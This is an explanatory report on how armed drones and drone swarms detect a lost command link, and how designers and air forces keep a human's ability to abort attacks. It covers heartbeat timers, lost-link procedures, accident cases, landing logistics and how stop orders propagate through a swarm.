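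The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has an interest in showing that such weapons work. A test without a data link would also leave few operator logs or video recordings to check his account against. The report is plausible given what the separate components can already do, but it describes a single test.

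### Continuing, listening and switching off

Descriptions of drones that "need no link" often run together three different designs.

A drone that *can continue without a link* has enough software to carry on when no commands arrive, but it may or may not obey a command that does arrive. ISW reports that the Russian Tyuvik attack drone can fly by stored maps and image recognition, without satellite navigation or contact with its pilot. A Tyuvik with a working receiver could in principle still obey an order to turn away.

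A drone that *keeps listening while it continues* leaves its receiver on throughout the attack and accepts an authenticated stop order for as long as it has time to turn away. Jamming may block the order, but the human gets another chance to stop the attack if the drone flies out of the jammed area, the jammer's crew switches the jammer off, or a relay gets close enough for the order to get through.

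A drone that *switches its receiver off* cannot be stopped by radio even in perfect conditions. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones are of this kind if his account is correct. A drone whose receiver stays on but whose software ignores every order after lock-on is, for practical purposes, the same. In both cases the designer or commander has chosen to give up the ability to abort, whereas other designs lose it only through enemy action, terrain or a fault.

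One reason designers move decisions onto the drone is to avoid detection, since radio transmissions can reveal its position. The Fourth Law's plans include a drone that flies out, drops a bomb and returns in complete radio silence. But a receiver gives off very little, so a designer can turn off the video transmitter and leave the command receiver on. The operator would then transmit only to stop the attack, and would have to learn of any change at the target from somebody else. This works with a simple radio but not with Starlink or a mobile-phone network, where the drone's terminal has to transmit to stay connected.

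Saving weight is a weaker reason, because a basic command receiver weighs only a few grams, far less than the warhead. A satellite terminal is much heavier and more expensive, but a cheap drone flying hundreds of kilometres may have no other way to receive an order. In that case, designers must either fit the terminal or give up the ability to abort.

The third reason is fear of hostile commands. An IEEE Spectrum article quoted on the link blog skybrian explains that if a drone has no link to a pilot, the enemy has nothing to cut or imitate. Authentication protects against forged orders, but an enemy may extract the keys from a captured drone or find a flaw in the receiver's software. A designer can limit the damage by building a receiver that accepts only the order to stop. An enemy who broke into it could cancel attacks but not send the drones against their own side.

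## How a drone decides it has lost contact

A drone may receive nothing because the operator has sent no orders or because the orders are not arriving. The control station sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals, so that the drone can tell the two cases apart. Each heartbeat that arrives resets a timer on the drone. If the timer runs out, the software declares a lost link and switches to the behaviour set for that case before the flight.

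### A timer that every message resets

Spacecraft engineers use a slower version of this timer. NASA's *Onboard Systems* describes a command-loss timer that resets to a fixed value, for example a week, whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the software assumes that the receiver or another part of the command chain has failed, and tries backup hardware. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the Saturn probe Cassini would change its configuration and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then change other parts, waiting five to seven hours after each change, and repeat the cycle until a command got through.

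The Cassini spacecraft could wait days before deciding it had lost contact, but a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers a kilometre in 25 seconds. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a messaging standard for small drones, describes one heartbeat message a second as typical on a radio link and counts the link as lost after four or five are missed. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for a common open-source autopilot, gives a default timeout of 5 seconds. Weapons may use different values from these civilian systems, but their designers face the same trade-off between detecting a lost link quickly and avoiding false alarms.

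Receiving heartbeats also doesn't prove that a person is able to supervise the drone. According to MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, that software library keeps sending heartbeats even if the control program around it has frozen, unless the developer turns on an optional check. Even when the program works, the operator may be absent or looking at frozen video. A designer could address this by, for example, sending heartbeats only while the operator holds down a switch and live video is arriving. Heartbeats also need the same authentication as abort orders, because an enemy who could forge them could keep the timer from running out.

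### Two meanings of silence

When the timer runs out, the drone can be programmed to continue its attack unless the operator tells it to stop, in which case jamming disables the operator's veto. If it is instead programmed to stop unless told to continue, jamming ends the attack.

*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a 1958 document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes how the US Air Force made turning back the default for its nuclear bombers. Before take-off, Strategic Air Command crews learned a point on their route where they had to turn for home unless they had received the "go" word. This let the command launch its bombers on a warning that might be false. In tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about one crew in twenty would have turned back against the president's wishes. The Air Force expected that with better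 radios the word would reach close to 100% of the aircraft.

The chief of staff wrote that ballistic missiles "could not be turned back" once launched, and that the United States would not want to launch them on a warning it had not confirmed. A bomber could be recalled until it released its bombs. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a report from the period, adds that bomber crews had to check a "go" order against decoys and wait for a second, confirming order. Headquarters could still call them home even after that.

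A bomber that had received no order by its turn-back point went home, but after a confirmed order it could carry on without further contact. Drone software can likewise change its response to silence partway through a flight, and the designer decides when. If the drone needs fresh confirmation until late in its final run, the human keeps control for longer, but the enemy also has longer to stop the attack by jamming.

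The bomber procedure depended on the crews obeying it. Burr (2010), introducing Air Force films from the period, cites a former B-52 pilot who recalled that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. On a drone, software enforces the rule, so there is no crew to disobey it or to notice that an order makes no sense.

### How long to wait

A short timer detects a real link failure quickly, but it also trips (runs out and triggers the lost-link behaviour) when a few heartbeats go missing by chance. Suppose a control station sends one heartbeat a second during a 600-second flight, and each has an independent 30% chance of being lost. That link is still usable, because an abort order sent three times has a 97% chance of arriving at least once.

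The chance that five particular heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. But a run of misses can begin at almost any second of the flight, provided that the heartbeat before it arrived, which happens 70% of the time. The average number of such runs per flight is therefore about:

**600 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 1.02**

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.02), or about 64%. The table shows the same calculation for longer timers and for a swarm of 50 drones.

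| Misses before the timer trips | Distance flown in that time at 40 m/s | Chance of at least one false trip per drone | Drones out of 50 with a false trip, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 m | 64% | 32 |
| 7 | 280 m | 9% | 4 |
| 10 | 400 m | 0.25% | 0.1 |

Waiting for ten misses instead of five nearly eliminates false trips, but it delays the drone's response by 5 seconds, during which it flies another 200 metres. Whether that delay matters depends on how far the drone is from its target when it loses the link. The drone in the earlier example has to start turning away at least 160 metres from the target. If its rule is to stop the attack when it loses contact, and a jammer cuts the link at 600 metres, a five-miss timer turns it away at about 400 metres and a ten-miss timer at about 200. If the jammer cuts the link at 500 metres, the ten-miss timer runs out at 100 metres, which is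 too late to turn away, and the drone hits the target.

When colleagues proposed the 5-second rule, ArduPilot developer Randy Mackay worried that false trips would make drones return or land unexpectedly (*Copter GCS failsafe*, 2014). Repeated false trips also lead people to switch off the alarm. In *Failsafe Changes*, a thread on ArduPilot's user forum, someone reports constant lost-link alarms while the screen is still updating. The reply suggests that the time-out may be too short for that radio and recommends disabling the alarm for now. On an armed drone, the equivalent fix would remove the rule that stops an attack when the drone loses contact with its operator.

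Some systems avoid part of the problem by waiting before they respond to a dropped link. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, describes how a drone that loses its manual controller can hover or circle for a set time before it does anything else, which gives the link a chance to come back. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) defines a similar interval, called the "decision time", during which the link has dropped but does not yet count as lost. Its length depends on the airspace and the operating conditions.

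A drone diving at a target cannot wait to see whether the link recovers, but its timer can change with the phase of flight. If the five-miss rule applies only during the 30-second final run, the chance of a false trip falls from 64% to about 5%. The ten-miss rule can cover the rest of the flight, when the drone is circling and a delay of a few more seconds matters much less.

### Why jamming breaks the calculation

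All these figures depend on the assumption that each heartbeat is lost or received independently of the last one. In practice, losses tend to come in runs, because a jammer is either on or off, and a drone that flies behind a hill loses every message until it comes out again.

When a drone misses 180 of 600 heartbeats sent one second apart, the pattern of losses determines whether its timer trips. If all 180 are lost in one three-minute block, a timer set to trip after ten consecutive misses is certain to trip. If a jammer switches on for 3 seconds in every 10, the drone never misses more than three in a row, and even a timer set to five never trips. The average loss is 30% in both cases, so a designer who knows only the average cannot choose a sensible time-out. Recordings of how real links fail under jamming would be much more useful.

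Losses are also correlated between drones. Fifty drones near the same jammer will tend to lose their heartbeats at the same moment. If false trips average 0.1 per flight, the likelier pattern under jamming is many flights with no trips and a few in which most of the swarm trips together, rather than single drones tripping occasionally.

A drone that counts only consecutive misses can also fail to detect a badly degraded link. If every fourth heartbeat gets through, a five-miss timer keeps resetting even though the drone is losing 75% of its messages. An abort order sent once would probably be lost too. The drone would detect the problem if it also measured the share of heartbeats received over, for example, the last 20 seconds.

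### When the link comes back

If a drone undoes its lost-link response as soon as contact returns, it will go back and forth at the edge of radio coverage, turning for home each time it loses the link and resuming its mission each time it picks up a heartbeat. Civilian autopilots prevent this by waiting for the operator to act. A drone running ArduPilot stays in its lost-link mode after contact returns until the operator selects another. With Betaflight's *GPS Rescue*, a function for small quadcopters, pilots must move the control sticks by more than 30% to take back control. Pilots are instructed not to touch the sticks until the video is back and steady.

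An armed drone is dangerous if a brief improvement in reception restores its permission to attack. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule to prevent this in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a drone's software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. A drone might have permission to navigate and follow a target but not to attack it.

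Oktenli's example is a loitering munition inside an area where a commander has approved attacks. It loses its data link, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the camera, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, the munition may attack on the basis of that single update or momentary connection.

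Under Oktenli's rule, a drone's permissions shrink at once when a required condition fails. Depending on the mission, restoring them takes some combination of good evidence that persists for some time, independent confirmation and fresh operator input. A munition circling near civilians would need a stricter test than a short-range system defending against a mass attack. The drone would lose only the permissions whose evidence had failed, so it could keep navigating, tracking or relaying messages. Oktenli sees this as part of the answer to the objection that an enemy could create a safe zone by jamming continuously.

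Stop orders should be exempt from the slow recovery. One authenticated message is enough for a drone to call off an attack, even if it is too little evidence to resume one. The article does not discuss this exemption.

### Permission flapping and hysteresis

Oktenli uses the term "permission flapping" for when a drone switches back and forth between permission states because its evidence hovers around a threshold. The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for lowering the permission state and a different one for restoring it. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching when the temperature hovers around 20.

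*Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, Oktenli's project page for a small wheeled robot, describes software that scores how far the robot can trust its sensors, from 0 to 1. The robot drops to a lower permission level when the score falls below 0.6, and moves up again only when it rises above 0.8. If successive scores were 0.65, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.62, the robot would change level four times with a single threshold at 0.6, but with the two thresholds it would drop once and stay at the lower level.

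The robot must also spend a minimum time at each level before moving up. Control theory supports this delay. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that a system that switches too quickly between modes can become unstable, even if each mode is stable by itself. Staying long enough in each mode, on average, prevents this. However, the mathematics concerns stability, and designers cannot use it to decide how many seconds of clean signal justify an attack.

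A guard in the robot's design allows at most two changes of level in any 10-second period. Unless it exempts downward changes, this limit conflicts with Oktenli's own principle, because an enemy could provoke two quick changes and leave the robot at the higher level when its sensors fail again.

### Tying permission to its evidence

Oktenli also wants each permission to lapse if the evidence behind it changes. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, smoke hides the truck for four seconds, and the software then finds a truck on the other side of the road. Because this may be a different truck, the drone cannot transfer the approval from the original track to the new one under his rule.

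He says that changes to the camera frame, navigation fix, target track or software version, among other things, should trigger a new check. The camera frame changes many times a second, so a working version would have to specify how much change requires a check. If the rule is too strict, the drone can never attack, and if it is too loose, approval to attack the first truck also applies to the second.

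Fresh operator input is the strongest safeguard in the proposal and the hardest to provide for a swarm. In a swarm of 50 drones, the five-miss timer would trip on about 32 during a ten-minute flight. If an operator had to restore each drone's permission to attack, a request would arrive about every 19 seconds, and one person handling them all would soon be tempted to approve them without looking. Longer timers would reduce the number of requests, except when jamming trips the timers on most of the swarm at once.

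### Has anyone tried it?

Oktenli proposes that testers jam and deceive a weapon while continuously recording its permission state. They would check that permissions shrink at the declared point and do not return too early. They would also pulse the jamming to see whether this makes the weapon switch repeatedly between attacking and holding back. He argues that Pentagon rules already call for testing under electronic attack but do not make the permission state a standard measurement.

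The rule is still a proposal, and no trial on an armed drone appears to have been published. Oktenli has run more than 27,000 simulated trials of his related software, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), which is designed to restore permissions in stages. Its documentation lists tests with real hardware in the loop as still missing.

*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract by Oktenli submitted to DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs of the robot's software. Unsafe actions made up 3.4% of the total, compared with 42.3% for a simple threshold and 18.7% for an established method of switching to a backup controller. The abstract proposes 75 runs on a physical robot to test whether the advantage holds up under real sensor noise. In those runs, an unsafe action would be a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the robot's current permission level.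 If the simulations used the same definition, the 3.4% measures how well the software kept to its own limits, but not whether it restored permissions at the right time.

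## What military drones do when the link is lost

When the timer runs out, a drone follows instructions that its crew loaded earlier. Air forces have detailed lost-link procedures for their large drones, which cost millions of dollars and fly near crewed aircraft. They designed these procedures for a single aircraft, which usually flies a planned route back to a runway.

### From the lost signal to the runway

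NATO's *STANAG 4671* is an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. Its first edition, from 2009, requires every flight manual to include an approved lost-link strategy. Under the accompanying guidance, the drone should store its lost-link route on board so that it can follow the route without receiving any signals.

On the MQ-9 Reaper, this route is called the emergency mission. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) tells crews to plan it before take-off and check its status at least once an hour. As the aircraft moves, the pilot has to keep updating the route to avoid storms, enemy threats, high ground and restricted airspace. At low altitude, crews also have to allow for wind and for the turn the drone would make if it lost its link, so that it stays at least one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) from high ground.

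On the way home from a distant mission, the pilot deletes waypoints from the emergency route as the drone passes them. Otherwise the drone could turn round and fly back to one if it lost its link. The pilot keeps deleting waypoints until the whole route is within direct radio range of the crew at the airfield, typically 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres). If the satellite link then fails, the airfield crew has a good chance of reaching the drone by radio.

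When the link fails, an alarm sounds and a warning appears in the control station. NATO recommends that the station also display the drone's predicted position, based on its flight plan and its progress before contact ended. Meanwhile the drone tries to reconnect to its own station or any other available one. In American airspace its transponder may broadcast the code 7400, which signals to air traffic controllers that the pilot has lost control of it. In a 2016 notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told controllers to find out which procedure was programmed for that flight. It moved the instruction into its permanent rules for controllers in 2017.

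Under NATO's guidance, a drone that loses its link can act on its own, for example by flying home on a course meant to regain the link, circling a set point, or going to a site where a crash should not kill anyone. The course home may include a climb to get clear of hills.

If the drone gets home without regaining contact, it has to land itself. Under the NATO standard, an automatic landing system must abandon an approach that strays outside set limits, provided the drone is still high enough to climb away safely. Some drones lack such a system. In 2023 the US Air Force was still phasing in automatic landing on the MQ-9, alongside the older method of having a crew at the airfield land it by remote control.

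A drone that cannot reach a runway needs a safe place to crash. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026) covers the Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone. Planners choose "termination points" on empty land and "ditch points" at sea, away from shipping lanes and oil rigs. Points on land must be on military property in the United States, and abroad the host government must approve them. After an engine failure, the Global Hawk has about 45 minutes of battery power for controlled flight, so planners try to keep an approved emergency airfield within its gliding range of 150 nautical miles throughout the route.

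NATO also allows a flight termination system, which ends normal flight immediately, but designers cannot meet the requirement by destroying the whole aircraft in the air with explosives.

### What the rules say about weapons

The NATO standard does not cover carrying or releasing weapons, deliberate interference with the command link, or flight that the crew cannot predict. It leaves national authorities to deal with these separately. Later editions keep these exclusions. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, which works from the third edition, lists all three, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists deliberate interference as an exclusion in the 2019 edition. A drone can therefore meet the standard even if nobody has tested its lost-link behaviour under jamming or with a live warhead on board. Most loitering munitions are too light for this standard, but NATO has a separate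 one for small drones, *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014).

The MQ-9 manual's weapons rules rely on people. The crew must keep the master arm switch and the trigger off until it intends to fire. After landing, ground staff make the weapons safe before the aircraft taxis back, and they may not approach until the pilot has confirmed that all switches are safe and the parking brake is set. Without a link, the pilot cannot confirm any of this from the aircraft's own data. Nobody can send the order to fire either, so the missiles should stay on the aircraft, but the ground staff have less assurance that it is safe to approach.

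According to the manual, even a momentary link interruption could switch the MQ-9's laser from training mode to the mode used for real targeting. Crews who notice an interruption while using the laser have to make the laser safe and then restore its normal setting.

### When the procedure fails

On 13 September 2009, controllers lost command of an MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) reports that the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed US aircraft brought it down over a remote area in the north. It hit a mountainside, and no civilian harm was reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E fighter shot it down with a missile after repeated attempts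 to regain control.

The Air Force did not explain the loss of control in its statement that day. The lost-link program may have failed, or a fault may have kept the aircraft from following it. The last safeguard was another aircraft close enough to reach it. One fighter could stop a single Reaper, but probably not dozens of small drones flying off in different directions.

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal, it should have returned to base but flew northwest because a software fault let it depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's action also contributed.

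Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that the helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around Washington. It mentions no conflicts with crewed aircraft. A Navy spokesman told CBS News in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that the helicopter was still about 40 miles from the capital. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, the kind of reconnection NATO's guidance recommends.

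A fault in lost-link software can stay hidden through many normal flights because the software takes over only when contact is lost. In a swarm, every drone may have the same fault, and jamming could trigger it in all of them at once.

Sometimes a drone disappears. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes a Predator, an older armed drone, that lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile. It never returned to base, and its wreckage was recovered the next day. In July 2011, another Predator carrying a Hellfire lost the link that sends its data back to the crew, and it was presumed to have crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. A third Predator lost its link in September 2017, and investigators had not found the wreckage when they finished. The U.S. Air Force report attributes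 that loss to the failed link and an inability to restore it, for unknown reasons. That year, an Army Shadow, a smaller reconnaissance drone, also went missing after a launch in Arizona and was found in Colorado.

Accident reports leave out flights on which a drone lost contact and came home normally, so these cases are a poor guide to how often the procedures fail.

### From one aircraft to a swarm

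People can keep clear of a drone that has lost its link if they know where it will go. This is harder to predict in a swarm, because the software may change routes and divide up targets during the flight. The NATO standard excludes unpredictable flight, which can include this behavior. A swarm's emergency routes also take more work to keep current. If one operator applied the MQ-9's hourly check to 40 drones, a check would be due every 90 seconds. In practice, the software would have to update the routes itself and keep each one clear of the other 39.

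Some rules cover several aircraft under one pilot. NATO requires the flight manual to state how many drones a control station can safely handle. In airworthiness criteria for a civil drone, the FAA (2022) requires tests of command-link and GPS failures at the highest number of aircraft per pilot. That would be a good starting point for testing armed swarms, provided the testers cut all the links at once. But military manuals are still largely written for one aircraft. The Global Hawk manual, issued in April 2026, normally requires two working control links for a flight, which helps when one radio fails but not when a jammer blocks both.

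A safety target set per flight hour allows more failures per flight for a swarm than for a single drone. Where designers cannot meet NATO's targets for individual failures, the standard can accept a combined rate of one catastrophic failure per 100,000 flight hours. Forty drones flying for an hour accumulate 40 flight hours, so about one such swarm flight in 2,500 would include a catastrophic failure. This estimate excludes deliberate jamming, which could affect all 40 drones at once.

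Returning home also requires navigation. An MQ-9 must take off with all its combined inertial and satellite navigation units working, and if one fails, it needs at least two to continue the flight. Inertial navigation calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, so jamming does not stop it, but its errors grow with time. A small drone with cheaper sensors may have much larger errors. If its heading is wrong by 2 degrees, it will be about 700 metres off course after 20 kilometres. False satellite signals could lead it farther away.

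A drone also needs enough fuel or battery power to return. MQ-9 crews decide before a mission how much fuel the aircraft needs to get home, and must not deliberately let it drop below that amount before turning back. In poor weather with no alternative airfield, they may have to add enough for two to four hours of circling. A loitering munition with 50 minutes of battery has no comparable reserve, and if a commander uses its full range, it can't return.

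A Reaper also needs a runway at least 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) long, while small drones need much less. Its missiles hang under its wings, where ground staff can reach them after a normal landing. Some loitering munitions can land too, but the warhead is inside the body that touches the ground, so a safe landing depends on the fuze not setting it off as well as on how the drone is flown.

### Forty drones return together

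Suppose that 40 loitering munitions are circling 18 to 22 kilometres from a landing strip. They can land on grass, and their batteries last 50 minutes. With 25 minutes left, a jammer cuts every command link. All 40 turn for home at once and fly at 40 metres per second. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every drone can still navigate.

The nearest drone arrives after 7.5 minutes and the farthest 100 seconds later. The average gap between arrivals is about 2.5 seconds, or 100 metres. If the drones were scattered at random over those distances, about 13 of the 39 gaps would be shorter than one second, or 40 metres. If the drones are all at the same altitude, small navigation errors could cause collisions as they start to circle the strip.

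Giving every drone its own altitude would reduce that risk. If the levels were 30 metres apart and started at 150 metres, the highest drone would fly at 1,320 metres. Climbing there from the lowest level at 3 metres per second would take 6.5 minutes, use extra battery and perhaps make the drone easier to detect.

Four drones could instead share each of ten levels, which would need only 270 metres of height. Four drones evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 300 metres would be about 470 metres apart along it. But they would need to exchange position data or follow a timetable to keep that spacing, and jamming may also have cut the links between them.

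The drones take much longer to land than to arrive. If the strip can receive one drone a minute, the first lands 7.5 minutes after the link fails and the eighteenth after 24.5 minutes. The batteries run out at 25 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with faster landings or more strips.

| Landing arrangements | Drones that land | Drones that run out of battery |
|---|---|---|
| One strip, one landing a minute | 18 | 22 |
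| One strip, one landing every 30 seconds | 36 | 4 |
| Two strips, one landing a minute on each | 36 | 4 |
| Three strips, one landing a minute on each | 40 | 0 |

With one strip and one landing a minute, 22 munitions would crash near the people waiting to receive them. Losing the link earlier would not solve this, because the last drone would need 46.5 minutes of battery to fly home and wait its turn to land. It would have less than 42 minutes left even if the jamming began as soon as the outward flight ended.

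The drones that land are also dangerous. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding on landing, the chance of at least one explosion in 40 landings would be about 4%. If one team needed five minutes to make each munition safe, 18 munitions would take an hour and a half. The team could not safely start while other drones were still landing every minute or falling nearby.

Contact might return as the drones get closer to the operator, who could then send some of them elsewhere. But at 10 seconds per drone, instructing 40 drones individually would take almost seven minutes, nearly as long as the flight home. A single order dividing the swarm between several landing sites would be much faster, though somebody would have to prepare those sites before launch.

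### Return, hold, land, ditch or continue

Returning is a sensible default for a Reaper, but it concentrates a swarm's warheads in one place. The alternatives have different problems.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk | What changes with a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Battery, navigation, a clear route and a prepared site | A live warhead arrives near friendly people | Paths converge and drones queue to land |
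| Hold | Battery and airspace where the drone can circle | The enemy shoots it down or keeps jamming until the battery runs out | Drones can keep their existing spacing, but their batteries may run out together |
| Land nearby | Flat, empty ground and a warhead that is safe on landing | Civilians or enemy troops find it first | Recovery teams have many sites to search |
| Ditch | An empty crash site on land or water, and a way to reach it | The warhead explodes, or survives and remains dangerous | Each drone needs its own crash point |
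| Continue the attack | An approved target and onboard guidance | Nobody can respond to a change at the target | Many drones may repeat the same mistake |

Holding is best suited to short interruptions, because the operator may regain contact within seconds and the drones do not have to converge on a landing strip. But drones that circle close to the jammer can remain out of contact, so a better holding area would be farther back, with enough room for all of them. They also need a second instruction for when their batteries run low.

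Landing away from base is difficult even with a pilot in control. In August 2025 an MQ-9 lost engine power because of a damaged wire, and its crew brought it down on a fairly isolated patch of apparently flat ground. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, a team had to remove sensitive equipment and demolish the rest of the wreckage on site. A small drone needs less space, but without a link nobody can use its camera to check for people on the ground.

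Deliberately crashing a drone doesn't necessarily destroy its weapon. In one accident, an Ohio Air National Guard crew could not restart their drone's engine or glide the aircraft back to base, so they crashed it on an unpopulated mountainside. The aircraft and its missile survived mostly intact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and an Army team had to destroy them. A munition that disarms or destroys itself would reduce this danger, but only if the mechanism works after a crash.

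A commander might argue that continuing the mission is safer than any of these options. If the operator has just approved a strike on a tank in an empty field, hitting it could endanger fewer people than sending a live warhead home or leaving it beside a road. This argument is strongest in the last seconds of an attack, when little is likely to change and the drone may not have time to turn away. It weakens as time passes since the operator last saw the target, and it is weak for a drone that is still searching, because no human has approved its target.

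The safest combination for drones that have not yet started an attack is probably to hold briefly, return only as many as the landing sites can receive, and ditch the rest at separate points. Ditching all 40 on a grid with 200 metres between points would take an area of about 1.4 by 0.8 kilometres. The Global Hawk's planners can get ditching sites approved in advance, either on military land or by a host government. Near a front line, the launching side may not control any empty ground, and people who later farm or cross the area could find up to 40 unexploded warheads.

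## How a stop order spreads through a swarm

The 40 munitions in the last example lost every command link at once. But jamming often cuts off only part of a swarm. An operator who wants to stop the attack then has to get the order to as many drones as possible before they reach their targets.

### Broadcast, relay and leader

The simplest method is a direct broadcast. The operator sends one message to the whole swarm, and each drone that receives it checks it and turns away. Reaching 40 drones takes no longer than reaching one. But if there is a jammer at the target, the drones closest to it are the least likely to receive the message and have the least time left to turn away.

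A broadcast can also fail before it leaves the control station. In July 2023, wind blew a 500-drone light show in Melbourne out of formation. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes how the pilot's first order to hold position reached no drones because the pilot had not selected any. The second order, five seconds later, reached every drone connected to the control computer. An attack drone flying at 40 metres per second would have covered 200 metres in those five seconds. About a minute after the second order, the computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones, and seven of the rest were still trying to perform the show. In all, 427 drones fell into the harbour. The wind caused most of the damage, and show drones don't coordinate with each other as a true swarm does, but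 the pilot still had some drones holding, some flying home, some landing and a few continuing the show.

Drones can also pass the order to each other. In flooding, each drone repeats the order once, when it first receives it, and ignores later copies. The order can then get around a hill or a jammer if an unbroken chain of drones leads past it. A swarm of 40 drones needs at most 40 transmissions. Five hops at a tenth of a second each take half a second. If the drones transmit only once every 5 seconds to avoid detection, the same five hops can take 25 seconds, and a drone flies a kilometre in that time.

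Gossip algorithms save transmissions by having each drone repeat a message only with a certain probability. Haas, Halpern and Li simulated this in *Gossip-Based Ad Hoc Routing* with 1,000 randomly placed radios and found that the message tended to reach either most of the network or hardly any of it. When radios beyond the first few hops repeated the message with probability 0.65, it reached over 90% of the radios at middle distances in 70% of runs, but fewer than 10% of them in another 20% of runs. A 40-drone swarm is much smaller, so the split would probably be less sharp. Even so, gossip is poorly suited to stop orders, because it saves at most about 35% of transmissions and operators send very few stop orders. Coverage also dropped at the edge of the network, where radios have fewer neighbours, and in an attack the drones at the edge may be the ones nearest the target.

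The third method is to send the order to a leader drone, which passes it to the others. The operator needs only one good link, but if the enemy shoots down or jams the leader, the order doesn't reach the other drones. Verbruggen adds that centrally controlled swarms are slow to distribute commands.

*Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways for robots to follow a leader. With flooding, each robot copied the leader or the first neighbour that had already done so. With consensus, each robot matched the average movement of its neighbours. Operators steered the swarm significantly more effectively with flooding, although consensus kept it better together. Averaging would be a poor way to spread a stop order, since a drone with one neighbour turning back and four flying on would mostly keep going.

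A designer can combine methods. The operator can broadcast the stop order to every drone, and each drone can repeat the first copy it receives, whether or not the swarm has a leader.

### The odds of reaching all 40

Suppose that each of 40 drones has a 95% chance of receiving a broadcast, independently of the others. On average, two drones miss it. The chance that all 40 receive it is:

**0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13**

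If the operator sends the order three times and every attempt is independent, a drone misses all three with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. The chance that all 40 receive at least one copy rises to:

**(1 − 0.000125)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.995**

Under jamming, the attempts are not independent, because stop orders, like heartbeats, are lost in runs. Suppose a jammer blocks 4% of drones on average throughout all three attempts, and random losses account for the other 1%. Repeating the order then fixes only the random losses, so the chance of reaching all 40 drones is about 0.96⁴⁰, or 20%.

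If a jammer instead blocks the whole swarm 5% of the time and no drones the rest of the time, all 40 drones receive the order in 95% of cases. That is much higher than 13%, but in the other 5% of cases no drone stops.

| Pattern of losses | Chance that all 40 receive the order | Drones that miss it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, independent losses | 13% | 2 |
| Three attempts, independent losses | 99.5% | 0.005 |
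| Three attempts, 4% of drones jammed throughout | 20% | 1.6 |
| Three attempts, whole swarm jammed together 5% of the time | 95% | 2 (40 or none) |

Repeats therefore help most when they differ, for example in frequency, route or transmitter position. Spacing them out also helps if the drone is moving out of a jammed area. In the earlier example of a 30-second final run, the order was ready 10 seconds before the point of no return, which leaves time for three attempts four seconds apart.

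### When jamming splits the swarm

If the drones relay messages, a stop order given to one drone can reach the rest only if a chain of working links still connects them all. Engineers draw the swarm as a graph, with a point for each drone and a line for each link. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, a 2026 paper on repairing broken swarm networks, counts the separate groups of connected drones using a matrix called the Laplacian. The diagonal of the matrix gives each drone's number of links, and an entry of −1 marks each pair of linked drones. The matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups. If the second-smallest eigenvalue is above zero, all the drones are connected, and an order given to any one of them can in principle reach every other.

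*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that losing a single link can cascade into a loss of communication across the network. This is most likely when that link is the only one connecting two groups. A drone with five links can usually lose one without much effect, but drones spread out over several targets may not have five neighbours in range. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats broken contact as normal for drones that disperse to search an area, and notes that each drone needs to know its neighbours' states to keep a safe distance. After a partial abort, a drone that missed the order could manoeuvre as if its neighbours were still flying towards the target when they have turned round, which makes a collision more likely.

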